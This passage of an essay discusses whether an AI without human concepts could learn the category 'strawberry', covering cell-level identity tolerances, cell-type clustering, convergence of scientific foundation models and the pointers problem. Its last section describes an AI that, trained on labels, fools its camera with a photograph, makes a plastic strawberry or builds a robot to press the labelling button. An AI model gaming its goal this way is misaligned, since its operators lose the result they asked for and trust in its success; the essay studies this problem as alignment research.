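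People matter more when the model has to predict what will happen next. If growers disappeared, seedlings would gradually replace the cloned varieties and mix their genes, and plum-sized berries would probably become rarer. By Slater's test of whether properties stay together, the garden strawberry is a stable category for a grocer but less stable for someone forecasting the next thousand years.

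Growers also leave traces in the data. A human-blind model trained on satellite images of farmland would find genetically identical plants in straight rows on several continents, and it could best predict the next row by inferring that something was planting them. The model could then acquire a crude variable for farmers without being shown a person. Engineers could reduce this risk by replacing the images of fields with tissue and DNA data, which should be enough to reveal the hybrid.

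### What a shared genome summarises

Wentworth uses the typical genome of a tree species as an example of a natural latent. Once you know that genome and some general facts about the world, studying one tree of the species tells you little more about another far away. You can also estimate the genome from any moderately large sample of the trees. For a single variety of strawberry, one plant is nearly enough, because the others are its clones.

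People could tell that something like the genome existed long before they could read it, because something had to carry the information that made the trees so similar. Wentworth distinguishes having a variable from knowing its value, and a model could likewise have a variable for strawberries before it had a DNA sequencer. The category can also survive surprises about its members. People still called trees "trees" after microscopes showed them that wood contains cells, and they kept the word "strawberry" after learning that the flesh is a stalk.

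Some rough arithmetic shows how much a shared sequence can summarise. A strawberry's pollen grain carries about 800 million base pairs of DNA, which take two bits each to record, or 1.6 billion bits altogether. Let *G* be that number, and suppose each of *n* plants differs from the typical sequence in ways that take *d* bits to describe. Recording every plant separately takes *nG* bits. Recording the typical sequence once, followed by each plant's differences, takes

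*G* + *nd* bits.

If *d* is 1% of *G*, the second method gives a description about 90 times shorter for a thousand plants. For one plant, the description is 1% longer than writing down that plant's sequence.

Wentworth makes the same point with a thought experiment. If the Earth were destroyed and a single tree remained, much of the tree's DNA sequence would no longer predict anything far away, so it would stop being a natural abstraction even though nothing inside the tree had changed. Whether a sequence is a good summary therefore depends on how many similar things there are, as well as on the thing itself. People can also make a category more natural by acting on it. Growers have planted clones of a garden hybrid around the world, so its genome now summarises far more plants than it did in 1766.

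A lone strawberry plant would still have a huge number of cells, nearly all with a copy of the same genome. A learner that treated cells as the plant's parts would find the same sequence in nearly every one, so the sequence would still summarize the plant very well. But the learner couldn't tell which parts of the sequence were typical of strawberries and which were peculiar to that plant. The achenes would help a little, because each contains an embryo with its own mixture of its parents' genes. One berry therefore provides a sample of about two hundred offspring, though they vary only in the ways their parents' genes allow.

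### Copying one berry

An AI that already has one strawberry may not need the category. It could copy the object in front of it, and a good enough copy would be a strawberry even if the AI had no variable for the kind. The shared genome would still save a great deal of work, because the AI could sequence a few of the flesh cells and assume that nearly all the others have the same DNA. It would have to treat the embryos separately.

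If the AI starts with a room of supplies and no strawberry, its operators do have to convey what a strawberry is, in a way that rules out fakes. Even if the AI understood the category perfectly, much of the copying would remain to be done. Two berries from the same plant have the same genome in their flesh, but they differ in size, shape and number of achenes, partly because bees pollinate some flowers better than others. The genome doesn't specify the position of every cell in the flesh, so the AI would have to make one berry and then measure where its cells had ended up.

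## What "identical at the level of cells" requires

After an AI measures one berry and builds a second to match, somebody has to judge whether the two are identical at the level of cells. Nearly every molecule will be in a different place, so the judge needs a rule that takes two microstates and returns yes or no.

Mathematicians call such a rule an equivalence relation if it meets three conditions. Everything must be equivalent to itself. If A is equivalent to B, B must be equivalent to A. And if A is equivalent to B and B to C, A must be equivalent to C. Every coarse-graining gives an equivalence relation, in which two microstates are equivalent if they fall in the same group.

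A rule with a margin of error breaks the condition about A, B and C. Suppose two cells count as being in the same place if they are within 10 micrometres of each other, and one cell is 8 micrometres further left in berry B than in A, and 8 further left again in C. Then A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. The judge could avoid this by laying a grid over each berry and checking only which box each cell is in. But then two cells a nanometre apart, on either side of a grid line, would count as being in different places. The margin of error is the better choice for this task because there are only two berries on the plate, but "identical" then means "close enough" and is no longer an equivalence relation.

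### What has to match

The judge first pairs the cells of the two berries one to one, which is possible only if both berries have the same number of cells. (Biologists need a convention to count the cells in some tissues, but the judge can use the same one for both berries.) The judge then compares the paired cells in four respects.

- **Position.** The judge may turn or shift a berry to get the best fit, since a strawberry shouldn't fail for lying on its side.
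- **Contacts.** Neighbouring cells exchange sugar and signals, so it matters which ones touch. Contacts don't settle position, because a mirror-image berry would have all the same contacts and yet no rotation would make it fit.
- **Type.** A skin cell should have a skin cell as its partner.
- **Internal state.** This includes the cell's size, the sugar and pigment it contains, and which of its genes are active.

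Each of these needs a tolerance, and so does the number of cells. Cheng and Breen (1992), in *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, found that the cells of a young strawberry multiply exponentially for ten days after the flower opens and stop dividing by the fifteenth. If one cell skips one of its last five divisions, it leaves 16 descendants where its counterpart leaves 32, so 16 cells have no match. A tolerance of one unmatched cell in ten thousand would allow this difference.

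"Identical at the level of cells" only describes how two objects compare, so two identical lumps of jelly would satisfy it trivially. The word "strawberry" has to exclude them. An AI that could choose which strawberry to make would benefit from choosing a small one.

### A berry in bits

Cheng and Breen separated the flesh of three strawberry varieties with enzymes and counted the cells. Their ripe berries averaged 3.8, 11.5 and 15.6 grams and contained 0.72, 1.96 and 2.94 million cells. That is close to 180,000 cells per gram in each variety, so a 20-gram berry should have about 3.7 million, not counting the achenes. Berries of that size are ordinary. UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service, reports averages of 16 and 22 grams in plots that received different treatments in a 2022 trial.

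The average cell took up about 6 million cubic micrometres, which is the volume of a ball 0.23 millimetres across. The flesh of the whole berry therefore fills about 22 cubic centimetres. Dividing it into cubes 10 micrometres wide gives 22 billion cubes, and specifying one of them takes 34 bits.

Nobody has settled how many types of cell a strawberry has, so we use the skin of another fleshy fruit, the dragon fruit, as a stand-in. *Single-cell and spatial transcriptomics reveals the spatiotemporal trajectory of the small peptide* distinguishes 26 clusters of cells in that skin. Some of the cells came from ageing fruit, so a few of the clusters may be stages of decay. We chose the table's figures for contacts and internal state for this example.

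| What the description records | Precision | Bits per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One of 22 billion cubes | 34 |
| Contacts | Yes or no for each of the 30 nearest cells, with each answer serving two cells | 15 |
| Type | One of 26 | 5 |
| Internal state | Ten quantities, at four levels each | 20 |
| **Total** | | **74** |

For 3.7 million cells this comes to about 270 million bits, or 34 megabytes. A shorter code is possible, because the order in which we list the cells carries no information. The genome takes up to 3.2 billion bits for all eight sets of chromosomes, more than ten times as many as the list of cells, but we need to write it down only once.

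A full physical description of the berry is much longer. The measured entropy of water at room temperature corresponds to about 12 bits per molecule. If the berry's 2 × 10²⁴ atoms were all in water molecules, describing its microstate would take about 8 × 10²⁴ bits, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many as the genome and the list of cells together.

Stricter tolerances hardly affect this comparison, though they have a much larger effect on which berries count as identical. Recording positions to one micrometre instead of ten adds 10 bits per cell, and distinguishing 655 types instead of 26 adds fewer than 5.

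### Changing the tolerances

Suppose the judge compares berry A with four others, using either 8 broad cell types or 26 narrower ones, and a position tolerance of either 10 or 50 micrometres. Paired cells must always have the same type.

| Compared with berry A | 8 types, 50 µm | 26 types, 50 µm | 8 types, 10 µm | 26 types, 10 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with every cell within 5 µm and all 26 types right | Identical | Identical | Identical | Identical |
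| The same copy, but 1,000 skin cells have the wrong narrow type and the right broad one | Identical | Different | Identical | Different |
| Berry A itself, after losing 0.1 g of water | Identical | Identical | Different | Different |
| Another berry from the same plant, with 3.5 million cells | Different | Different | Different | Different |

The 10-micrometre rule gives an awkward result for the drier berry, because it implies that a strawberry left on a plate would soon stop being identical to its earlier self. If a round berry 35 millimetres across loses a tenth of a gram of water, about two drops, and shrinks evenly, the cells at its surface move about 29 micrometres towards the centre.

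A better rule would measure distances between neighbouring cells. When the berry dries, two cells 0.2 millimetres apart move only about a third of a micrometre closer together, well within the 10-micrometre tolerance. But this rule alone would accept a copy 5% wider than the original, with every gap between neighbours 10 micrometres too wide. The judge should therefore combine a strict tolerance for neighbours with a looser one for the whole berry.

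For the whole berry, the tolerance can't be much more than 90 micrometres, half the usual distance between the centres of neighbouring cells, because beyond that a cell may be closer to the wrong partner. It also shouldn't be less than a few micrometres, because warming a strawberry by one degree moves its surface cells by about one micrometre. Instruments can work within this range. *Automatic analysis of the 3-D microstructure of fruit parenchyma tissue* describes X-ray images of apple and pear flesh with pixels 5 micrometres wide, sharp enough to measure 500 to 1,500 separate cells per image. A judge would need several thousand such images to cover one strawberry.

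### Where cell types come from

A human-blind model could apply all these position rules, because they need only a unit of length. Types are harder, because they might be another human convention.

Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, gives a reason to think that cell types are more than that. Biologists learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying mouse muscle cells, so the category supports predictions even across species. He also points out that biologists can legitimately classify cells in several ways, including by developmental history, structure, function and location. He compares this to the problem of defining species and answers it with a version of Boyd's property clusters.

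Gross (2023) observes in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?* that biologists often assume these classifications coincide, though nobody has shown that they do. Some biologists hope single-cell sequencing will let them replace these classifications with one based on data alone. In this technique, biologists isolate cells in tiny droplets, tag the RNA in each droplet with a barcode unique to that droplet, and count the pieces of RNA from each gene. Software then sorts cells with similar counts into clusters.

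Gross thinks this hope repeats the mistake of the pheneticists, who tried to classify organisms by overall similarity. A difference in a few genes may change what a cell does, while two cells of the same type may differ in many genes because one is about to divide. An unweighted measure of similarity would get both cases wrong. He also notes that biologists choose their software by testing it on cells whose types they already know, and that they usually don't accept a new type until someone shows it has a distinct function.

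That makes the classification theory-dependent but not arbitrary. Gold is a real kind even though chemists check new instruments on known samples of it. But a human-blind model has no labelled cells to check against, so it would have to determine its own settings.

### The resolution setting

One setting matters more than the others. The most common programs link each cell to the cells most similar to it, and then look for clusters with many links inside them. They try to maximise

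Σ [*L*/*m* − *γ*(*K*/2*m*)²],

where the sum is over clusters, *m* is the total number of links, *L* is the number of links inside a cluster, and *K* is the number of link ends in it. The first term is the share of links inside the cluster, and the squared term is the share one would expect by chance. The number *γ* is the resolution, and whoever runs the program chooses it.

Suppose two groups of cells each have 10% of the link ends, and 1% of all links run between them, compared with the 2% expected by chance. Merging the groups changes the total by 0.01 − 0.02*γ*, where *γ* is the resolution, so the program merges them if *γ* is below 0.5 and separates them if it is above. The same cells are therefore one type at a resolution of 0.4 and two types at 0.8, the default in a popular program.

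That default can find clusters where there are none. *Model-based dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA-seq using generalized bilinear models* reports that the clustering program returned nine clusters when given pure random noise, which simulated cells that were all alike. With real data, the number of clusters also depends on the method. *Reproducible quantum clustering for single-cell transcriptome atlases* (2026) compares several methods at a resolution of 0.05. One found 10 clusters in an atlas of the human brain, while the others found 7 or 8. In an atlas of the optic nerve, the same method found 21 and the others found 14 to 16.

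Researchers sometimes choose the number of clusters and then look for a setting that produces it. *A human intestinal epithelial-mesenchyme-immune triple culture system for disease modelling* describes a laboratory model of the human gut for which two statistical measures favoured six clusters. The researchers thought one of the six contained two distinct populations, so they adjusted the resolution until they had seven. They may well have been right, but a model trained without human judgments would probably have produced only six.

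This freedom has limits. *Neuropixels reveal laminar microcircuit organization in monkey V1 in vivo* reports nine clusters of neurons from a monkey's visual cortex at the chosen resolution. At a lower resolution, four of them merged into one, two others merged into another, and the remaining three stayed the same. Lowering the resolution therefore removed some boundaries but did not create new ones elsewhere.

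Clusters can also recur when a program is run again. The programs consider cells in a random order, and *scICER* notes that this can make clusters appear or disappear from one run to the next. But in *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space*, 983 of 1,000 runs on about 122,000 human lung cells gave six clusters. The researchers had tried many settings and chosen this one partly for its consistency, so the agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems.

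Even a stable cluster may not be a single cell type. Lee, Illouz-Eliaz and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell, spatial transcriptomic atlas of the Arabidopsis life cycle*, measured gene activity in 432,919 nuclei of thale cress, from seed to seed pod. One cluster of flower cells kept appearing when they changed the program's settings, but it contained three types of cell, from the skin, the lining of the pollen sacs and the tissue around the egg. The program had grouped them because they were all making flavonoids. The red pigments of a strawberry are also flavonoids, so a program might wrongly group different types of cell in ripening fruit too.

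Lee and colleagues clustered the cells from each stage of the plant's life separately. They found 183 clusters in total and could identify 138 of them. When they ran the program again on each cluster, the 183 became 655. Neither figure is the number of cell types in the plant, because the same type could be counted at several stages, and many of the 655 were probably temporary states, such as a cell's response to its place in a bending stem.

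### Types as paths of development

Biologists usually distinguish a cell's type, which is fairly permanent, from its state, which changes with its circumstances. A single measurement can't show which differences will last. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, argue that much of the apparent continuity between kinds comes from looking at them at only one moment.

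They use the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. On their account, a new kind begins where a valley divides, and its members belong together because they are on the same path. Two cells that have just entered different valleys may resemble each other more than either resembles older cells further down its own valley. A program that clusters cells by similarity would then group the two young cells together, although they are already on different paths.

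In animals, some cells vary continuously and others fall into distinct types. Shay, Benoist and Grieshaber-Bouyer (2026), in *The cell cloud*, report that neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, form a single continuous sequence ordered by age, which researchers can divide into as many subsets as they like. By contrast, they describe the ionocyte, a rare lung cell revealed by single-cell sequencing, as sharply distinct from its neighbours. They conclude that a cell type is a "quasi-discrete attractor", a region of the landscape where cells tend to settle, with a few cells in between.

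The developmental account suits plants less well than animals. Many mature plant cells can start dividing again, and botanists have grown whole carrot plants from root cells. Serpico and Guala allow that some paths are reversible, but the more reversible a path is, the less it can define a kind. They also concede that people's interests determine which variables to track and how finely to divide the paths. A cell's development can branch at many points, and biologists study only the ones that matter to them.

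Even so, the account shows what the judge should count as internal state. If two berries look identical but their cells have begun to develop differently, the berries will stop matching within days. This matters little for the flesh of a ripe strawberry, which will mostly just soften and rot, but it matters more for the two hundred or so embryos in the achenes, since each could still become a plant.

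### Whether the phrase is too vague to use

One critic in the online debate about the strawberry task objected that "identical at the level of cells" is not a scientifically grounded concept. Biologists' remarks give this objection some support. *A who's who of cell types in skeletal muscle* lists 62 types but says there is no universal definition of a cell type. No fact about strawberries makes 26 the right number of types, or 10 micrometres the right tolerance.

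Defenders of the task can reply that it doesn't need a uniquely correct standard. A copy with every cell within 5 micrometres of its proper place also meets a standard of 10 or 50 micrometres, so nobody has to choose between them. The same reasoning works for cell types only if each broad type consists of whole narrow ones, as it did for the monkey's neurons. But different clustering methods may draw boundaries that cut across each other, so a copy could satisfy one classification and fail another.

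The simplest solution is to compare the measurements used to assign cell types instead of the types themselves. A garden strawberry has roughly 100,000 genes. Recording the activity of each gene in each cell on an eight-step scale would take 3 bits per gene, or about 140 gigabytes for the whole berry, which is still trillions of times shorter than the microstate. If every cell has nearly the same gene activity as its partner, then any method that sorts cells by gene activity will give the partners the same type, except for a few cells near a boundary between types.

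The cells can only be required to be "nearly" identical because, as Shay and colleagues explain, genes produce RNA in random bursts, so two cells that are biologically the same can contain different amounts of it at any moment. A rule that required equal amounts would compare molecules, which the AI is instructed to ignore. The tolerance has to be wider than the variation these bursts cause but narrower than the differences that matter, and it is hard to say where those differences begin when cells vary continuously, as neutrophils do.

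The reply is therefore much stronger for the number, position and contacts of cells than for their internal state. Walls hold each cell of a strawberry against the same neighbours for weeks, while the molecules inside it change places in trillionths of a second. This difference in timescale is a physical fact about plant tissue, and it allows a standard to ignore molecules and still fix the arrangement of the cells. Blood cells don't keep their positions in this way, so two drops of blood with matching cells would stop matching as soon as they flowed.

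Internal state is also harder to check. An X-ray can measure a berry's cells without cutting the berry, but sequencing destroys the cells it tests, so the judge could test only a sample and would damage the berries.

The operators should still choose definite tolerances, even if many choices would work. An AI with no stated tolerance could always make the two berries a little more alike, so it would have no reason to stop. Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that goes to extremes to make success slightly more certain would then apply to the copying itself.

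## What AI models trained on scientific data have learned

Tolerances help an AI only if it already has categories to apply them to. The closest existing models to a human-blind one are neural networks trained on molecules, DNA or gene activity instead of text. Researchers can use them to check whether a category forms without anyone teaching it, and whether separately trained models form the same categories.

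To make a prediction from an input, a network first computes a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar representations, so comparing the representations from two networks shows whether they group inputs in the same way.

### Measuring agreement between models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their main evidence came from comparing image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at language more closely matched the image models in which items they represented as similar.

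One of their measures counts shared neighbours. It takes the ten pictures that the image model represents most like a given picture, and the ten captions that the language model represents most like its caption, and checks how many match. For *n* items and *k* neighbours, the score is

(1/*n*) Σ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*,

where *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the neighbours of item *i* in the two models. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Huh's best pairs scored about 0.16. That is far above chance, but the models still disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten.

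Other measures compare all the distances between items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these measures give larger models higher scores even when there is no real agreement. For example, if two unrelated models each produce *d* random numbers for each of *n* items, a popular measure called centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, comes to about *d*/(*d* + *n*), or one half when *d* equals *n*. Real representations are less varied than random numbers, so the inflation is smaller, but it grows with *d*, and more capable models tend to have a larger *d*. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score highly by luck.

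Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole comparison. They counted only agreement above the 95th percentile of the shuffled comparisons. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which things are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree more about how far apart things are.

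*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because counting neighbours ignores both distances and items that are far away. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers all the items without using distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. This score also rose with capability, and its correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. These results are weaker evidence of large-scale agreement than they seem, because the link from an item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest set, so at least half the links are between nearest neighbours.

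The result about distances from You and colleagues is firmer. They gave shared links less weight when the two models disagreed about the links' length. When a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's weight to just over a third, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. When a mismatch of only 1% cut the weight by the same amount, the scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores, but they also shrank the advantage of the more capable models.

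Neighbours matter more than distances for sorting things into categories. Cell-clustering programs group cells using links between neighbours, so two models could differ on every distance and still produce the same clusters, as long as each cell had the same neighbours in both.

### Molecules and materials

Because people produce photographs and captions, models trained on them are poor evidence about what a model blind to humans would learn. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on chemical data. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input and predict energies and forces. Others read a molecule as a string of characters, or learn from the sequences or shapes of proteins. A few were ordinary language models. Models that predicted energies more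 accurately were more alike than the rest, as the claim of convergence required.

As the models' errors fell, their representations came closer to those of the most accurate model. Models that read strings agreed with models that read atomic positions more than any of Huh's language models had agreed with an image model. Models of protein sequence and models of protein shape agreed nearly twice as closely as the best pairs of string and atomic-position models for small molecules. This makes sense, because a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds.

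Gröger's criticisms apply less here than to the work on pictures. Edamadaka and colleagues used one layer from each model instead of searching for the best match, and most of their comparisons used tens of thousands of structures, which makes chance agreement small. The exception is a comparison of small molecules that used only 1,000 structures and a measure based on all the distances. In that comparison, a model called MACE-OFF predicted energies well but did not resemble the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. A competing model beat it on a broader test, which supports their explanation, but the case still shows that accuracy on one task doesn't guarantee a shared representation.

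The models did worse on unfamiliar structures. Most of the models that read atomic positions had been trained on solid materials. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave them large molecules, the predictions were poor, and nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information and closely resembled one another. Because models can agree even when they predict poorly, their agreement is evidence of a natural category only if they also predict well.

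Models that shared training data represented familiar materials more similarly than models that shared a design. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models do not yet have a universal representation of matter. Their measures compare whole representations, which can't show whether the models share any particular category.

### Genes and species in DNA

Studies of DNA have come closer to finding particular categories. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA to predict the next letter, without labelling the genes. In complex organisms, the coding stretches of a gene, called exons, alternate with introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. A model trained only to predict letters need not have a variable for exons or introns.

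Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a search for such variables by Arc and Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity of one layer of Evo 2 as a combination of a few features from a list of tens of thousands. They then looked for features that were active where biologists had marked a known element. They found separate features for exons, introns and the borders between them. Other features matched the coils and sheets that proteins fold into, although Evo 2 learned only from DNA and RNA letters.

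With so many features, a few are bound to match some label by luck, but a lucky match should fail on new material. These matches held. The exon and intron features also marked the genes of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data, though this is a weak test because mammoth genes are very similar to those of living elephants. Stronger evidence comes from bacteria, which have almost no introns and last shared an ancestor with us billions of years ago. The feature for coding regions in human DNA also picked out their genes.

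Arc's researchers also tested Evo 2 without using features. Cells stop building a protein when they reach a stop codon, one of the three-letter sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. But some bacteria read TGA as an ordinary part of a gene, and some single-celled organisms called ciliates stop only at TGA. The researchers inserted each sequence early in a gene and measured how much less probable the gene became according to Evo 2. The drop depended on which sequences mean "stop" in that organism, though for ciliates the model needed between 4,000 and 8,000 letters of context. If the model had learned only the spelling, it would have treated TGA the same way everywhere, so it has something close to a functional category.

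The boundaries of these categories don't always match the ones biologists draw. One feature is active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. It is also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, even after researchers scrambled the letters in those pieces. *Prophage* may therefore be too narrow a name for it. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes and found its signal clean in some and noisy in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636. A classifier trained on labelled examples, using Evo 2's representations, scored 0.680, so the model contains more information about prophages than this one feature captures.

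The most relevant evidence on a category like "strawberry" comes from work on whether Evo 2 groups related species together. Goodfire reported that, after some fitting, distances between bacterial species inside the model had a correlation of 0.98 with distances on the evolutionary tree, even for branches left out of the fitting. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day attempt to repeat this with 2,458 species. The correlation was 0.504 on the same species used for the fitting, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The difference may come from how each team chose its species. A critic of Goodfire's result also pointed out that related bacteria use the four DNA letters in similar proportions, so a model could place relatives together by tracking those proportions. Large groups of bacteria separate in both experiments, but neither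 experiment shows that the model has a variable for each species.

### Cell types in gene activity

Single-cell models learn from lists of how active each gene is in each cell. Because each list already describes one cell, the models can at most discover types of cell, not cells themselves.

The usual test is to give a model cells from a new dataset, cluster its representations without labels, and compare the clusters with the cell types biologists use. A large model fails if a much simpler method does as well, and one often does. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) states its result in the title and cites several earlier evaluations, one of which concludes that "one PCA still rules them all". Principal-component analysis (PCA) is a method more than a century old that finds the directions in which data vary most. *Harmonised benchmarking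 of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) compares six large models on several tasks, including clustering without labels, and finds that how well they generalise depends on the context.

This result counts against the large models, but not against cell types. If a simple method can separate two types, the difference between them must be large and easy to find in the measurements. The test also treats biologists' labels as correct, so a model that found a better way to sort cells would score lower for it.

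Some tests give the model a few labels. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) uses 1, 5, 10 or 50 labelled cells of each type and classifies other cells by their nearest labelled neighbours. If this works with a single labelled cell, the type must already form a tight group in the representation. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) instead trains a small neural network on the representations and tests it on cells from donors left out of its training. A good score here is weaker evidence of a category, because the added network could identify the type by combining information that the model itself never combined.

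### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can check a model of planetary motion against the known laws of motion, but they have no complete theory of the cell to check a biological model against. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

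Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force on a planet depends on the two masses and the distance between them. They trained the network further on a small number of true forces and used a separate program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. The method could have succeeded, because it recovered the correct law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

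Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. On this measure, one network scored 0.70 out of 1, the same as an untrained network. On a measure of whether it treated different boards differently, it scored 0.62, below the untrained network's 0.84. When they trained networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seem to merge boards that allow the same next moves. Similarly, a human-blind model that had to predict only the surface of a strawberry might merge fruits with quite different cells.

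*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with planets to how Vafa's team encoded positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

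What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. When a network received only the last two, a weighted sum of its internal numbers gave the force on the planet with an R² of about 0.999. When it received the last hundred, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit could be read from the internal numbers with an R² of about 0.998. The networks that received a hundred positions also predicted better. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and both descriptions are correct.

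The two networks learned from the same physics and differed only in how far back their input went, but they made different quantities easy to read. This is consistent with the theorems about shared latents, which concern the information a model contains. In Liu's simulations every planet orbits the same sun, so a planet's position alone determines the force on it. Both networks had that information, but only one represented the force almost exactly in a form that a weighted sum could read. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test requires researchers to know what they are looking for; a search for forces alone would not have found the ellipses.

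### What people put into the data

Critics of convergence argue that none of these models learns from nature directly, because people design the instruments, choose the samples and decide what to record. Combining many datasets covers more of the world, but still only as people measure it. On this view, models agree because their training data reflect the same human choices. If the critics are right, shared training data should make models alike, as Edamadaka found.

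The human choices in training data are sometimes obvious. *Cell-JEPA* (2026) describes a model trained on 800,000 cells that its developers found by searching a database for human kidneys, so the model could not have discovered that kidneys differ from livers. In a later stage of training, Evo 2's data included tags giving each organism's biological classification, so its knowledge of species came partly from human labels. Arc also left out viruses that infect complex organisms, for safety. As intended, Evo 2's predictions about which mutations damage the proteins of human viruses were useless. Leaving a subject out of the data can therefore work, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a human-blind model.

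A human choice can explain a category only if it gives the model information about that category. Choosing which genomes to sequence doesn't tell a model where an exon ends. Evo 2 also learned from RNA that people selected, but cells had already removed the introns from much of it, so people didn't choose the cut sites there either. The objection that people put the categories into the data is therefore weak for exons, stronger for species, and decisive for whole cells in single-cell data, where the experiment sets the boundary. Units and conventions are easier to correct for. Edamadaka's models used two conventions for the energy of separate atoms, and a simple correction made their errors comparable.

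We can test the objection by changing the human choices and checking what stays the same. In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Wu (2026) trained a model, GenomeOcean, on environmental samples containing mixed DNA from many organisms, and found that its representations corresponded closely to those of Evo 2. This suggests that not everything Evo 2 learned came from having a curated catalogue of species. Both models still depend on sequencing machines, and the match needs to be checked against shuffled data because such long lists of numbers can appear to match by chance.

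None of these models has identified cells from data about atoms. The largest structures that Edamadaka and colleagues used were proteins, which typically have thousands of atoms, while a strawberry flesh cell has about 5 × 10¹⁷ atoms. Evo 2 receives DNA but no data about the cell's membrane. None of the experiments looked for a representation of fruit in the models, and the tests of whether Evo 2 groups related species used only bacteria.

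In a more direct test, researchers would give a model the positions of molecules in living tissue, without cell outlines or labels, and look in the model for a variable that changes at every membrane. If the model predicted the tissue well and researchers found no such variable, that would be evidence that a learner does not need the category "cell". The orbit experiments suggest that researchers should repeat the test with different amounts of past data before accepting either answer.

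## Pointing a model at the category without human concepts

Suppose researchers ran a similar test on whole plants and found a variable that tracks strawberries. They would recognise it only by comparing it with fruit they had already sorted, and it would not yet be connected to an instruction. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. *The pointers problem* quotes him asking what in the environment, or in another model of the world, corresponds to the variables in an agent's own model. Here the operators have a category in mind and need to find the matching variable in the machine.

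### The fruit, the picture and the button

The obvious method is to show the model labeled examples of strawberries and other things. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, points out that an AI taught this way receives only patterns of pixels from a webcam. If it learns a category of pictures, it can complete its task by putting a photograph of a strawberry in front of the camera. The operators want it to learn the category of things that cause such pictures. As a research problem, he suggests building a program that could fool its own sensors and showing that it still pursues the real object.

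Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the causes of a label. A strawberry grows on a farm, and one person puts it on a pedestal in front of a webcam. A second person looks at it, decides it is a strawberry, and presses a button to label it. The operators mean the fruit, but "whatever makes her think of a strawberry" and "whatever presses the button" fit the labels even better. If she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, a theory about the button can explain the label, but no theory about fruit can. A capable AI that only tries to predict the labels will therefore learn the category "whatever presses the button". It might then make a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

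Letting the AI experiment makes this worse. If it presses the button when there is no strawberry, the label is positive, which supports the wrong theory. Arbital suggests that the AI could instead describe the possible meanings and ask which one the operators intended. It could also be conservative and stick to events very like the labelled ones, such as buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Or its designers could require a simple, direct relation between the object and the label that doesn't pass through the labeller's mind. But the AI might then find some very complicated property of the object that amounts to a description of how the labeller would react to it.

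A human-blind model has an advantage with the last approach because it starts with no theory of the labeller's mind. However, the button is a physical object, so a model with only physical concepts can still learn the wrong category.

### How many examples it takes

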